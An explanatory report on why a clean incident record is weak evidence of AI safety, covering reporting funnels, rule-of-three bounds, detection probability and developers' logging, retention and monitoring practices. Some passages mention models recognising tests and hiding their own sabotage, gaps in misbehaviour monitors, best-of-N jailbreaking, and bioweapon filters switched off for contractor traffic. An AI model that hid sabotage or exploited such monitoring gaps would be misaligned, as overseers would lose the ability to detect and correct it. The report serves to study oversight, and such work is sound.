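# How far "no known incidents" counts as evidence that deployed AI is safe: the limits of detection and reporting

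## What a claim of uneventful deployment says, and how a harm becomes known

Developers and evaluators sometimes cite an AI system's operating history as evidence that it is safe. They usually claim that the system has been used very widely and that nobody knows of a serious harm. A clean record is an operating history in which nobody knows of a serious harm of the kind in question. How much it supports a claim of safety depends on how likely such a harm would have been to come to light if it had occurred. Other industries have worked on that problem for decades, but the work on AI is young. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes best practices, validated methods and even common terms as "nascent".

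In April 2025 Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences, asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about departures from the company's safety team. Altman replied that something like a tenth of the world used OpenAI's systems and that "we are very proud of the safety track record", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety* (2025).

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a more guarded version of the claim when it reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*. The report assesses whether the developer's model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model "for weeks without major incidents". The *Sabotage Risk Report* also lists experience with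 earlier models among its grounds, on the reasoning that models in such wide use would probably have shown warning signs if they had been pursuing bad goals. An earlier review by METR (2025), of Claude Opus 4, also relied partly on experience with previous models and recommended work on incident tracking.

There is a good argument behind these remarks. Controlled tests before release cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being tested. Deployment exposes a model to real use on a large scale. In the same interview, Altman put weekly users at 500 million. If each of them held one conversation a week, a failure that occurred once in a million conversations would occur 500 times a week. Over a few months there would be thousands of cases, and at least a few ought to reach a doctor, a journalist, a lawyer or a rival company.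 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also argues that if AI progresses continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. An uneventful record would then reflect many small corrections, made, as Altman told Anderson, "while the stakes are relatively low".

Anderson replied that track record "isn't the issue", because the fear concerns far more powerful systems still to come. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses when states might relax a treaty restricting AI development, makes a related point and calls the absence of incidents "weak evidence". Both objections concern using the past record to predict future safety. The record may also miss harms that have already happened. The argument for deployment depends on the assumption that, if harms occur, "at least a few ought to reach" somebody who speaks up, and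 neither Altman nor METR gave a figure for how many would.

### Occurred, noticed, reported

A phrase like "without major incidents" can mean that no harm occurred, that nobody noticed any, or that nobody reported any. If no harm occurred, then, false alarms aside, nobody noticed or reported any, but harm can also occur and go unnoticed or unreported. A speaker can usually vouch only that nobody reported harm, or that the speaker's own staff noticed none in the use they examined, while the audience is likely to understand that no harm occurred.

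The gap between them can be very large. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal or self-harming users, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news articles, held two matching entries for 2024, both suicides. The researchers used OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models reply badly, then extended the results to other chatbots, to estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations that year. This rough estimate assumes that people use every chatbot as they use ChatGPT, and it counts bad replies, most of which may have injured nobody. But even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 24,000 such conversations, compared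 with two entries in the database.

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a coding agent issues a command to delete a customer's files, but a permission setting blocks it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database also admits "near harm" events. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, puts events that could plausibly lead to an incident in a separate category, hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still found the frameworks inconsistent. So "no incidents" from one organisation may be a stronger claim than the same words from another.

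"Serious incident" needs even more care because laws set their own thresholds for it, and the term means little unless the speaker names the law or framework. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the definition in the European Union's AI Act excludes many harms that are serious by any common-sense reading.

Exposure is the amount of use behind a record, counted in conversations, agent runs, users or time. Mengesha and colleagues define it as the opportunity for harm to occur, so most use may be irrelevant. Someone judging how chatbots treat suicidal users, for example, should count only conversations with such users. Knowing the exposure also helps distinguish a system that has become more dangerous from one that is just used more. In the case study, the estimated number of bad replies rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the relevant conversations tripled from 4 million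 to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60 percent to about a third.

The last term is detection probability, written *d*: the chance that an incident, once it has happened, ends up in the record that someone is relying on. With it, the number of known incidents one should expect is

exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × *d*

and a count of zero can come from a small value of any of the three. This is why a low *d* loosens whatever statistical bound one draws from a clean record. It is also why Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, hold that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often incidents get reported.

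In some fields, people have tried to estimate *d*. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation authority. Aviation has one central reporting system and at least ten others that supplement it. For AI, *d* surely varies enormously from harm to harm. A regulator investigates a fatal crash of a self-driving car, but nobody may ever investigate a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes, in a country where few journalists cover such things. Criminologists call offences that never reach the statistics the dark figure, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI incidents outside the published record.

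### The reporting funnel

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six successive filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. An invented case shows how each filter can keep a harm out. A seventy-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot wrongly replies that ordinary doses are fine. The combination raises the risk of internal bleeding, and within two weeks he is bleeding slowly from the stomach.

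In the simplest version, nobody *detects* the harm, including the man. He feels tired, blames his age, finishes the packet and recovers.

Or he collapses, and the hospital finds both the bleed and the two drugs. The doctors conclude that he made the common mistake of mixing his medicines, and nobody asks where he got the idea. The hospital records the harm as a drug interaction. This is a failure of *attribution*, because no one recognises that an AI system had a part in the harm.

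Suppose his daughter does ask, and he tells her about the chatbot, but he has deleted the conversation and cannot remember the wording. That leaves only his partial memory of the chat, whereas *recording* requires that somebody create a record of the harm and that the record survive.

If he has kept the conversation, she can send it to the company. Its staff correct the fault and offer a settlement on condition that the family keep quiet, and the family accepts. The record is complete and accurate, but it never reaches anyone who will report it, so the case stops at *disclosure*.

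If the family had refused, the daughter might have gone to a local newspaper in Portugal. The story could then have run in Portuguese without any database picking it up. *Capture* depends on how a database finds its material. The AI Incident Database relies on people sending in reports, and 123 named contributors account for more than four fifths of its submissions. Even if a reader did send in the article, it might go to a register that records only catastrophes, and one man's bleed would be outside its *scope*.

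The register is empty in every version, but the remedies differ. If an incident record exists, a franker company or a more diligent database can bring it out. If detection or attribution failed, there is no such record to disclose, and even an honest company can say that it knows of no harm. In the hospital version, the company has a record of the conversation and the hospital has a record of the bleed. Wei and Heim expect information about AI incidents to be scattered among many parties in this way, and argue for taking reports from more of them.

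An incident has to pass every filter, so the chances multiply. For a public database, *d* is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the incident having passed the earlier filters. If each were 0.8, *d* would be about 0.26. If each were 0.5, *d* would be 1 in 64. An incident can enter a developer's internal file without being disclosed or captured by an outside database, so *d* may be a good deal higher for that file than for the public record of the same system. How much a clean record shows therefore depends partly on who keeps it.

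### What engineers require of an operating history

Suppliers of industrial equipment were making this kind of claim long before chatbots existed. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Loebl (2013) recalls a company that wanted to put its software into new American nuclear power reactors. The company argued that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure, and Loebl had to find grounds for accepting or rejecting that argument.

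Engineers have a formal category for such arguments, "proven in use". It appears in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. IEC (2000), the first edition of the standard's seventh part, lets an assessor add up operating experience from several sites only if the software version is identical to the one now proposed, its inputs are similar, and there is an effective system for reporting and documenting failures. The statistical formulas that follow also require an adequate mechanism to detect any failure that may occur, and failure-free hours do not count without one.

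The standard gives the example of a system with a self-test routine for detecting hardware faults. If no hardware fault occurs during the operating period, that period provides no evidence that the routine works, however long it lasts, because there was no fault to detect. The same reasoning applies well beyond industrial controls. If nobody attempts a rare form of misuse for a year, that year provides no evidence that a chatbot's safeguard against it works.

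The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls these conditions "very demanding". It lists, as a minimum, a formal system for gathering failure data that distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones, recorded hours in use, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and records of every firmware revision. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a railway standard that, for the two highest safety levels, recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience, with even minor changes documented. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist whose message Loebl was answering, wrote that past behaviour supports an inference about future behaviour only if the relevant statistical properties of the two uses are the same. One of the requirements he gave is that the recording be "veridical", or true to what happened.

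Chatbots and AI agents fit these conditions badly. Users constantly bring them new tasks, so their operating conditions change, and the systems themselves change too. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that requiring an identical program hinders quick improvement of a machine-learning component through retraining. IEC 61508 calls for at least a year of service history. METR had weeks, but used them only as added support for a conclusion that rested on other evidence. The numbers in a standard for plant controls don't necessarily apply to AI, but the condition about recording failures does, because a count of uneventful conversations is weak evidence of safety unless someone can explain how a failure would have been detected.

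### Questions for a judge of the claim

A person who has to judge a claim of uneventful deployment can put these questions, in this order:

1. How much relevant exposure lies behind the record, and what rate of harm would a count of zero rule out, given a realistic *d*?
2. What does the developer record about the system's use, and how much of that does anyone review?
3. Has anyone gone back through the stored records to look for events that people missed at the time, and what did they find?
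4. Can anyone connect the system's outputs to what later happened to people, or to other computer systems?
5. Has enough time passed for the harm in question to show itself?
6. Would incident databases, the press or the courts have picked it up?
7. Did any law oblige someone to report it, and to whom?
8. Have other technologies had clean records that turned out to be wrong, and what hid the harm?
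9. Is anyone searching for the harm on a set plan, without waiting for a complaint?

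## How much a clean record can support: the arithmetic

Suppose a harm strikes each use of a system with the same small probability *p*, independently of every other use. The chance that *n* uses pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is very close to exp(−*np*). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that would still leave a clean run with a 5 percent chance, set exp(−*np*) equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* = 3, and with 95 percent confidence

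*p* ≤ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch's team applied it to published series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. They found that the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

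These figures are the highest rates compatible with the data, not best estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95 percent bound, adopted out of caution, can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. It advises using all prior knowledge about the risk and being "candid" instead of conservative.

### Harms that nobody sees

A surgeon who cuts a major artery notices. Most people who get bad advice from a chatbot may not, and this is where detection probability, *d*, comes in. Counts of rare, independent events approximately follow a Poisson distribution, here with mean *np*. If each event has a chance *d* of entering the record, the recorded events are a thinned Poisson count with mean *npd*. The chance of an empty record is then exp(−*npd*), and the same step as before gives

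*p* ≤ 3 / (*nd*)

Multiplying the rate by *n* gives the number of events compatible with a clean record, which is about 3/*d* regardless of how much the system is used. A developer with ten times the traffic can claim a rate ten times lower, but there may be just as many hidden victims.

For one billion conversations with no known harm, the bound is 3 events if detection is perfect (*d* = 1) and 3,000 if *d* is 0.001. With perfect detection, an empty record means that nobody was harmed, and 3 is the number of events expected in another billion conversations at the highest rate the bound allows. With *d* at 0.001, nearly all of the 3,000 events may already have happened undetected.

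Vets do this calculation when they certify that a country is free of a disease. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* covers a brain disease of sheep found in about 0.65 per 1,000 animals tested in Europe. At that prevalence, there is a 7 percent chance that all 4,092 tests would come back negative if surveillance caught every case, and a 26 percent chance if it caught half.

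*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that when a side effect turns up only after a drug goes on sale, regulators' guidance favours estimating its frequency with the rule of three, where *n* is the number of patients studied. The guidance advises against calculating a frequency from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. The users behind "billions of conversations" are like the patients behind those reports, since nobody followed up most of them.

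### How surprising the silence is

If a particular hazard had caused *M* harmful events, each with a chance 1 − *d* of staying hidden, the probability of an empty record would be (1 − *d*)^*M*, or roughly exp(−*Md*) when *d* is small.

| *d* | Events compatible with a clean record (3/*d*) | Chance of silence after 10 events | After 100 events | After 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
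| 0.1 | 30 | 0.35 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.37 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With 100 events and *d* at 0.01, the chance of an empty record is 0.37. With no events, an empty record is certain, false alarms aside. An empty record therefore favours "no events" over "100 events" by a factor of 1/0.37, or 2.7, and someone who started at even odds between the two should now be 73 percent confident that nothing happened. This is only weak evidence, even though the record covers a billion conversations.

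Polio in Nigeria is a real case where the answer later became known. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread for a long time without anyone noticing. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, broke detection into stages, much like the reporting funnel. For a case to be detected, a child has to become paralysed, the family has to reach a health worker, the samples have to be usable and the laboratory has to find the virus. They also broke wastewater sampling into stages. They estimated that the two systems together had only a 5 to 9 percent chance per month of detecting the virus if it persisted at a low level somewhere in the country.

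By July 2016 Nigeria had gone 23 months without a detection. Starting from even odds, the model gave an 85 percent probability that the virus was gone. If the virus were still circulating, with a 7 percent chance of detection each month, the probability of 23 months without a detection would be 0.93^23, or 0.19. With even starting odds, the probability that it was gone is then 1/(1 + 0.19), or 84 percent, close to the model's figure. That month the virus was detected in Borno, a state where conflict had cut off whole areas, and its genes suggested it had been spreading undetected for a long time.

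An estimate of 85 percent leaves plenty of room for that outcome. An earlier model, which Nightingale and colleagues describe, left much less. It put the chance of elimination by March 2015 at 84 percent, and the chance that a case would be detected by the end of that year if the virus had survived at over 99 percent. The virus had survived, but no case was detected until the following summer. The modellers had overestimated how well surveillance could detect the virus.

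### Doubt about the detector

So far *d* has been a known number. In practice an assessor may suspect that the monitoring cannot see a certain harm at all, for instance because the developer's filters search only for harms that somebody thought of. Say there is a 50 percent chance of such blindness. If the hazard is real, the chance of silence is then

0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−*Md*)

and this can never fall below 0.5. Silence can favour "no hazard" over "hazard" by a factor of at most 2, whether the record covers a million conversations or a trillion. In general, a probability *β* of blindness caps the factor at 1/*β*. Someone who began with a 10 percent belief in the hazard and a 50 percent fear of blindness can never get below about 5 percent by counting quiet days.

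The average detection probability *d* doesn't show how likely a monitor is to miss every incident. A monitor that catches each incident independently with probability 0.5 has the same average *d* as one that is equally likely to catch all incidents or none. After 100 incidents, the chance of having detected none is about one in 10^30 for the first monitor and one in two for the second.

Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) described this cap for software testing in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*. Testers who may overlook failures can still bound the failure rate at very low values, but they cannot raise their confidence in the bound above a certain level without very strong assumptions about how they detect errors. The researchers thought such assumptions would seldom hold in practice.

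Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out where confidence levels off for an assessor who takes the most pessimistic view that their prior beliefs allow. Let *θ* be the assessor's initial confidence that a program has no faults, *b* the failure probability it must stay under, and *φ* the initial suspicion that its runs are positively correlated, so that successes come in long streaks whatever the program's quality. After endless runs without a failure, confidence approaches

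*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *b*)*φ*)

In the paper's example of a nuclear protection system, *θ* is 0.7. If *φ* is 0.1 and *b* is tiny, confidence cannot rise above about 87.5 percent. The paper's possible reasons for a misleading streak include undetected failures and unrepresentatively easy test cases.

For software that nobody expects to be perfect, which surely includes every large language model, more clean runs eventually *lower* the assessor's confidence. A program that fails once in 100,000 runs should have failed many times in ten million. If nobody has recorded a failure by then, a broken detector is a better explanation than a good program. Salako and Zhao also found that a few observed failures can sometimes justify more confidence than none. A short list of confirmed incidents at least shows an AI developer that its monitoring can detect that kind of harm. Planted test cases can show this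 too, and they also let the developer estimate *d*.

### Why *d* differs from harm to harm

There is no single *d* to put into these formulas, because it varies even for one disease in one country. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) cites estimates that Brazil detected 91, 84 and 87 percent of its tuberculosis cases in three successive years, and notes that detection depends on each municipality's resources. Yet *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) points out that many methods of correcting for under-reporting treat the reporting probability as constant over time.

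Failures of AI systems vary far more in how easily they are detected. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classed 19 of 36 publicly documented failures as silent. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, since a crashed server sets off an alarm, and half of them were noticed within about two hours. Of the 13 safety and compliance failures, 62 percent were silent. All five failures in evaluation, the process meant to catch the others, were silent, and the median time to notice them was 720 hours. The sample is small and contains only failures that were eventually found, so it cannot yield a value of *d*. It probably understates the differences, because the best-hidden failures are missing from it.

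Three features of harms lower *d*. Some harms are diffuse. A model that slightly worsens a million people's financial decisions leaves no single victim with an incident to report. Others, as with the man on warfarin, have an ordinary explanation, so everyone can overlook the AI's part or deny it. And some are concealed on purpose, by a fraudster who uses the system or, in the case that worries METR and Anthropic, by the system itself. The argument that wide use would have exposed such a system works for clumsy attempts, but a model good enough at sabotage to be dangerous may also be good at hiding it, so *d* would be lowest for the most serious harms.

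The chance of an empty record is the product of the chances of no reports for each kind of harm. An empty record therefore limits each kind separately, to about 3/*d* events, where *d* is the chance that an event of that kind is detected and reported. For example, an empty record from a billion conversations might rule out more than four events of one kind but not a million of another.

A clean record is very strong evidence against frequent, conspicuous disasters. If an AI system had caused ten disasters, each with an independent 90 percent chance of becoming public knowledge, the chance of hearing about none would be one in ten billion. The prediction that chatbots would cause a mass poisoning every month was therefore wrong, even allowing for gaps in reporting.

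How often harm occurs matters as much as how visible it is. Kaur (2026) made this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about safety tests, where someone checks every answer. If a model gives 520 harmless answers in a row, the result favours a harm rate of 0.5 percent over one of 1 percent by a factor of about 14. The same 520 answers hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 200,000 from 1 in 100,000. Deployment makes up for rarity with an enormous *n*, but the strength of the evidence depends on *nd*, so a tiny *d* can cancel the advantage.

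### Bounds without a figure for *d*

Often nobody can defend a particular value of *d*. The economist Charles Manski developed a method for such situations called partial identification. The analyst starts with assumptions weak enough to be credible and reports the whole range of answers they allow, even if that range is very wide.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used this approach to bound the infection rate in the first weeks of the pandemic. By April 6, Illinois had tested about 0.5 percent of its people. With no assumption about the other 99.5 percent, the range for the infection rate was at least 99.5 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that the untested were no more likely to be infected than the tested, since people mostly got tested because they had symptoms or a sick contact. They also assumed that between 10 and 40 percent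 of negative results were wrong. The range shrank to between 0.1 and 51.7 percent, which is still huge, but a reader who accepts the assumptions has to accept the range.

For a clean AI record, the simplest version assumes only a maximum share of incidents that go unreported. If that share is at most 99 percent, *d* is at least 0.01, and the record is compatible with anything from 0 to about 300 events. Raising the maximum to 99.9 percent raises the upper end to 3,000. If an assessor cannot exclude 100 percent, there is no upper end. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend Manski's bounds for research based on AI incident databases, which over-represent highly visible events. They note that the interval widens as the unreported fraction grows.

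The assumption about who got tested can also be adapted to reviews of AI conversations. Suppose a developer reviews one conversation in a thousand and finds no harm. That alone puts no limit on harm in the other 99.9 percent. But if the reviewers picked the most suspicious conversations, it may be fair to assume that the rest are no worse. Under Manski and Molinari's formula, leaving sampling error aside, the overall rate of harm is then at most the share of cleared conversations that the reviewers may have cleared wrongly. If that share could be 1 in 100,000, a billion conversations could contain up to 10,000 harmful ones.

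The assumption fails if some users have learned to phrase their requests so that nothing looks suspicious. Stronger assumptions would narrow the range but make the result less credible, as *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) acknowledges.

### What the formulas take for granted

*Independence.* The rule of three treats a billion conversations as a billion independent trials, but many are near copies of each other, and a fault in one update can affect all of them at once. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* when uses come in clusters of *m* with a correlation of *ρ* inside each cluster. Clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 cut a billion conversations to the equivalent of roughly 290 million. With the same correlation, clusters of 10,000, which could easily arise when a company runs one prompt template all day,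 cut it to about a million. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce "dangerously optimistic" claims. Detection failures can also be correlated, which brings back the problem of blindness. A filter that misses one instance of a new kind of fraud will probably miss the next thousand.

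The bound applies only if the system and its use stay the same, as in a proven-in-use argument. If a developer replaces its model every month, only about 83 million of a year's billion conversations are with the current version, and the bound on that version's rate of harm is twelve times looser. Counting conversations with earlier versions requires evidence that the versions are alike. Kaur notes that a clean result on one mix of inputs places no limit on the rate of harm under another mix, unless something links the two. A clean year of office work with a coding agent is therefore little evidence that the same agent is safe in a hospital.

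*Known exposure.* Here *n* counts only relevant use. If one conversation in a thousand concerns medicines, a billion conversations contain a million relevant ones, and the bound on dangerous medical advice is 3/*d* per million of those. An outsider usually knows neither the total number of conversations nor the number of relevant ones. The bound on the number of hidden events, 3/*d*, still holds because it does not depend on *n*. For harms that take months to appear, recent conversations provide less evidence than older ones, so the calculation needs a further correction.

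Anyone applying the rule of three has to decide in advance which harm to count and when to stop counting. Developers tend to cite their record while it is clean, but the rule's 95 percent confidence no longer holds if they choose the stopping point after seeing the data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for tests before release. Its method bounds the probability that the next output will contain a failure unlike any seen so far, and the bound stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever the tester stops. The method still needs independent samples of tasks, and it can use a cheap, error-prone judge of failures only if the tester also obtains correct labels for some of the outputs.

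## Finding out what the developer records and reviews

When a chatbot harms someone, the evidence is often in the conversation. The developer can find that evidence only if it keeps the conversation and a person or program checks it for that kind of harm. Whether both happen depends on the product, the contract that covers it and what the developer's filters can detect.

### From a message to a reviewer

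Suppose the man on warfarin asked about ibuprofen in the consumer version of Claude. While he chats, Anthropic runs classifiers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes these as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations of its usage policy. Several can run at once. Other software computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse images.

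Nothing here is likely to flag his conversation, because he broke no rule by asking and the danger is in the answer. OpenAI also says it uses its abuse monitoring logs to enforce its usage policies and mitigate harmful uses. A developer can search for bad answers to honest questions, as OpenAI did when it estimated how often its models reply badly to suicidal users, but it first has to decide which kind of bad answer to search for.

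Even for misuse, detection works best where people have already catalogued the harm. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation. About 84 percent came from matches with known images, and 13 percent from a classifier that can recognise new images.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, an unflagged chat stays in a user's history until the user deletes it, and Anthropic then erases it from its systems within 30 days. If the user lets Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If a classifier flags a chat, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. The records kept longest are therefore of chats that the filters recognise. If the filters missed a harm and the user deleted the chat, no record of it may remain by the time anyone complains.

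It is harder to find out whether a person ever reads a conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the procedure for business customers of its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These rules do not include a figure for how many conversations reviewers read.

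Enforcement totals don't supply the missing share. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or almost 8,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). That total doesn't show how many bans followed human review, how many were imposed by software, or how many were for serious rather than trivial violations.

### Conversations that the developer does not keep

Many businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that lets them build it into their own products. Anthropic has published two different defaults for storing this traffic. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it commits to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days. In *API and data retention*, it states that it doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for certain models. Someone judging the record of a product built on the API would need to know which default applied to it.

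Approved business customers can also get zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not keep their inputs and outputs after returning the reply.

| Service | Prompts and answers that the developer keeps |
|---|---|
| Claude API, standard terms | Up to 30 days, or none by default |
| Claude API, zero data retention | None after the reply, unless a classifier flags them |
| Claude's most capable models | At least 30 days by default |
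| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days for most features, longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | None for eligible features, apart from images that may show child abuse |

Zero-data-retention agreements have exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, and it also keeps the classifiers' results for customers with such an agreement. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. After giving notice, it may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Unflagged text is not kept, so if a new kind of harm comes to light, nobody can search earlier unflagged conversations for it.

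Deleting each conversation immediately also hides misuse spread over many conversations. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will succeed. Since June 2026, it has therefore required 30-day data retention for what it calls Covered Models, such as Claude Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered businesses an alternative in August.

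OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the safety systems then compatible with zero retention assessed each interaction separately. Its alternative, Private Safety Processing, keeps the text on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated systems examine related interactions together. If they detect a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. The customer can then investigate and decide whether to share the text. The scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, where zero retention never applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

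Anthropic then announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of a rolling window of traffic, which customers can store in their own cloud accounts. The flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use even Claude Fable 5.2 with zero retention for their internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still run on that traffic.

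Both schemes may well detect more than a filter that checks one message at a time, but they inform the customer of an incident instead of the developer. A bank's security team could confirm a serious case and tell nobody, and the developer could still say it knew of none. Cloud platforms divide the records further. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the stored text stays with Amazon. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an unsolved problem in monitoring.

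### A thousand false alarms for every true one

Suppose that one conversation in a million is harmful. A classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. In a billion conversations it would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | about 999,000,000 |

There are about 1,100 false flags for each true one. Reading every flagged conversation, at two minutes each, would take more than 33,000 hours, or about a year's work for 18 people.

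If the staff instead read 1,000 flagged conversations at random, they would expect to find 0.9 harmful ones and would have a 41 percent chance of finding none. In that case, the developer could truthfully announce that people had read a thousand suspicious conversations and found no harm, even though a thousand harmful conversations had taken place. The detection probability *d* is the classifier's 0.9 multiplied by the share of flags that staff read, one in a thousand, which gives 0.0009. By the 3/*d* rule, finding none is compatible with up to about 3,300 harmful conversations.

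A second, stricter classifier can reduce the number of flags that people have to read. Anthropic tested a two-stage monitor for misbehaviour by its own models and published the results in its August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the true ones. If a second stage cut the million false flags above by the same factor and lost half the true ones, about 5,400 false flags and 450 true ones would remain. One person could read them all in five weeks. The software would miss more true cases, but *d* would rise from 0.0009 to 0.45 because people could read everything it flagged.

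Mowshowitz worries that the discarded cases may follow a pattern, in which case the average of 0.45 would hide a kind of harm that the monitor never catches. The 90 percent is also uncertain, because a developer measures it on already labelled examples, and the classifier may do much worse on a harm that nobody thought to include.

### Summaries in place of transcripts

Developers can also study use without having staff read conversations. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. It works in stages:

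1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and extracts some attributes, such as the language, the number of turns and a short summary of the topic. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that lie close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or users.
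4. A further check removes descriptions that might still identify somebody. A model then arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Analysing many conversations together can reveal patterns that nobody thought to search for. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own. OpenAI's researchers later studied ChatGPT use with a related method, in which models classified the messages so that no researcher had to read them. Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's new safeguards also analyse conversations automatically, but they produce alerts about individual customers' activity rather than descriptions of activity across many users.

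Clio's privacy protections hide rare events by design. A harm that occurs in one of every million conversations appears about once in a sample of a million, and Clio never displays a group of one. A larger sample helps only if the harmful conversations are similar enough to form a group of their own.

Common harms can also go unnoticed. The man's chat might be placed in a group called "questions about combining painkillers with other medicines", alongside thousands of chats with correct answers. The title describes only what people asked about. To find out whether they got good advice, the developer would have to add an attribute such as "the answer could cause injury" and have a model judge it. Like any classifier, that model would miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones.

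### Eleven months without filters or logs

In May 2025, Anthropic began using classifiers that block its models from helping to make biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which is based on the August risk report, and Mowshowitz, who also read the report, both give totals of roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

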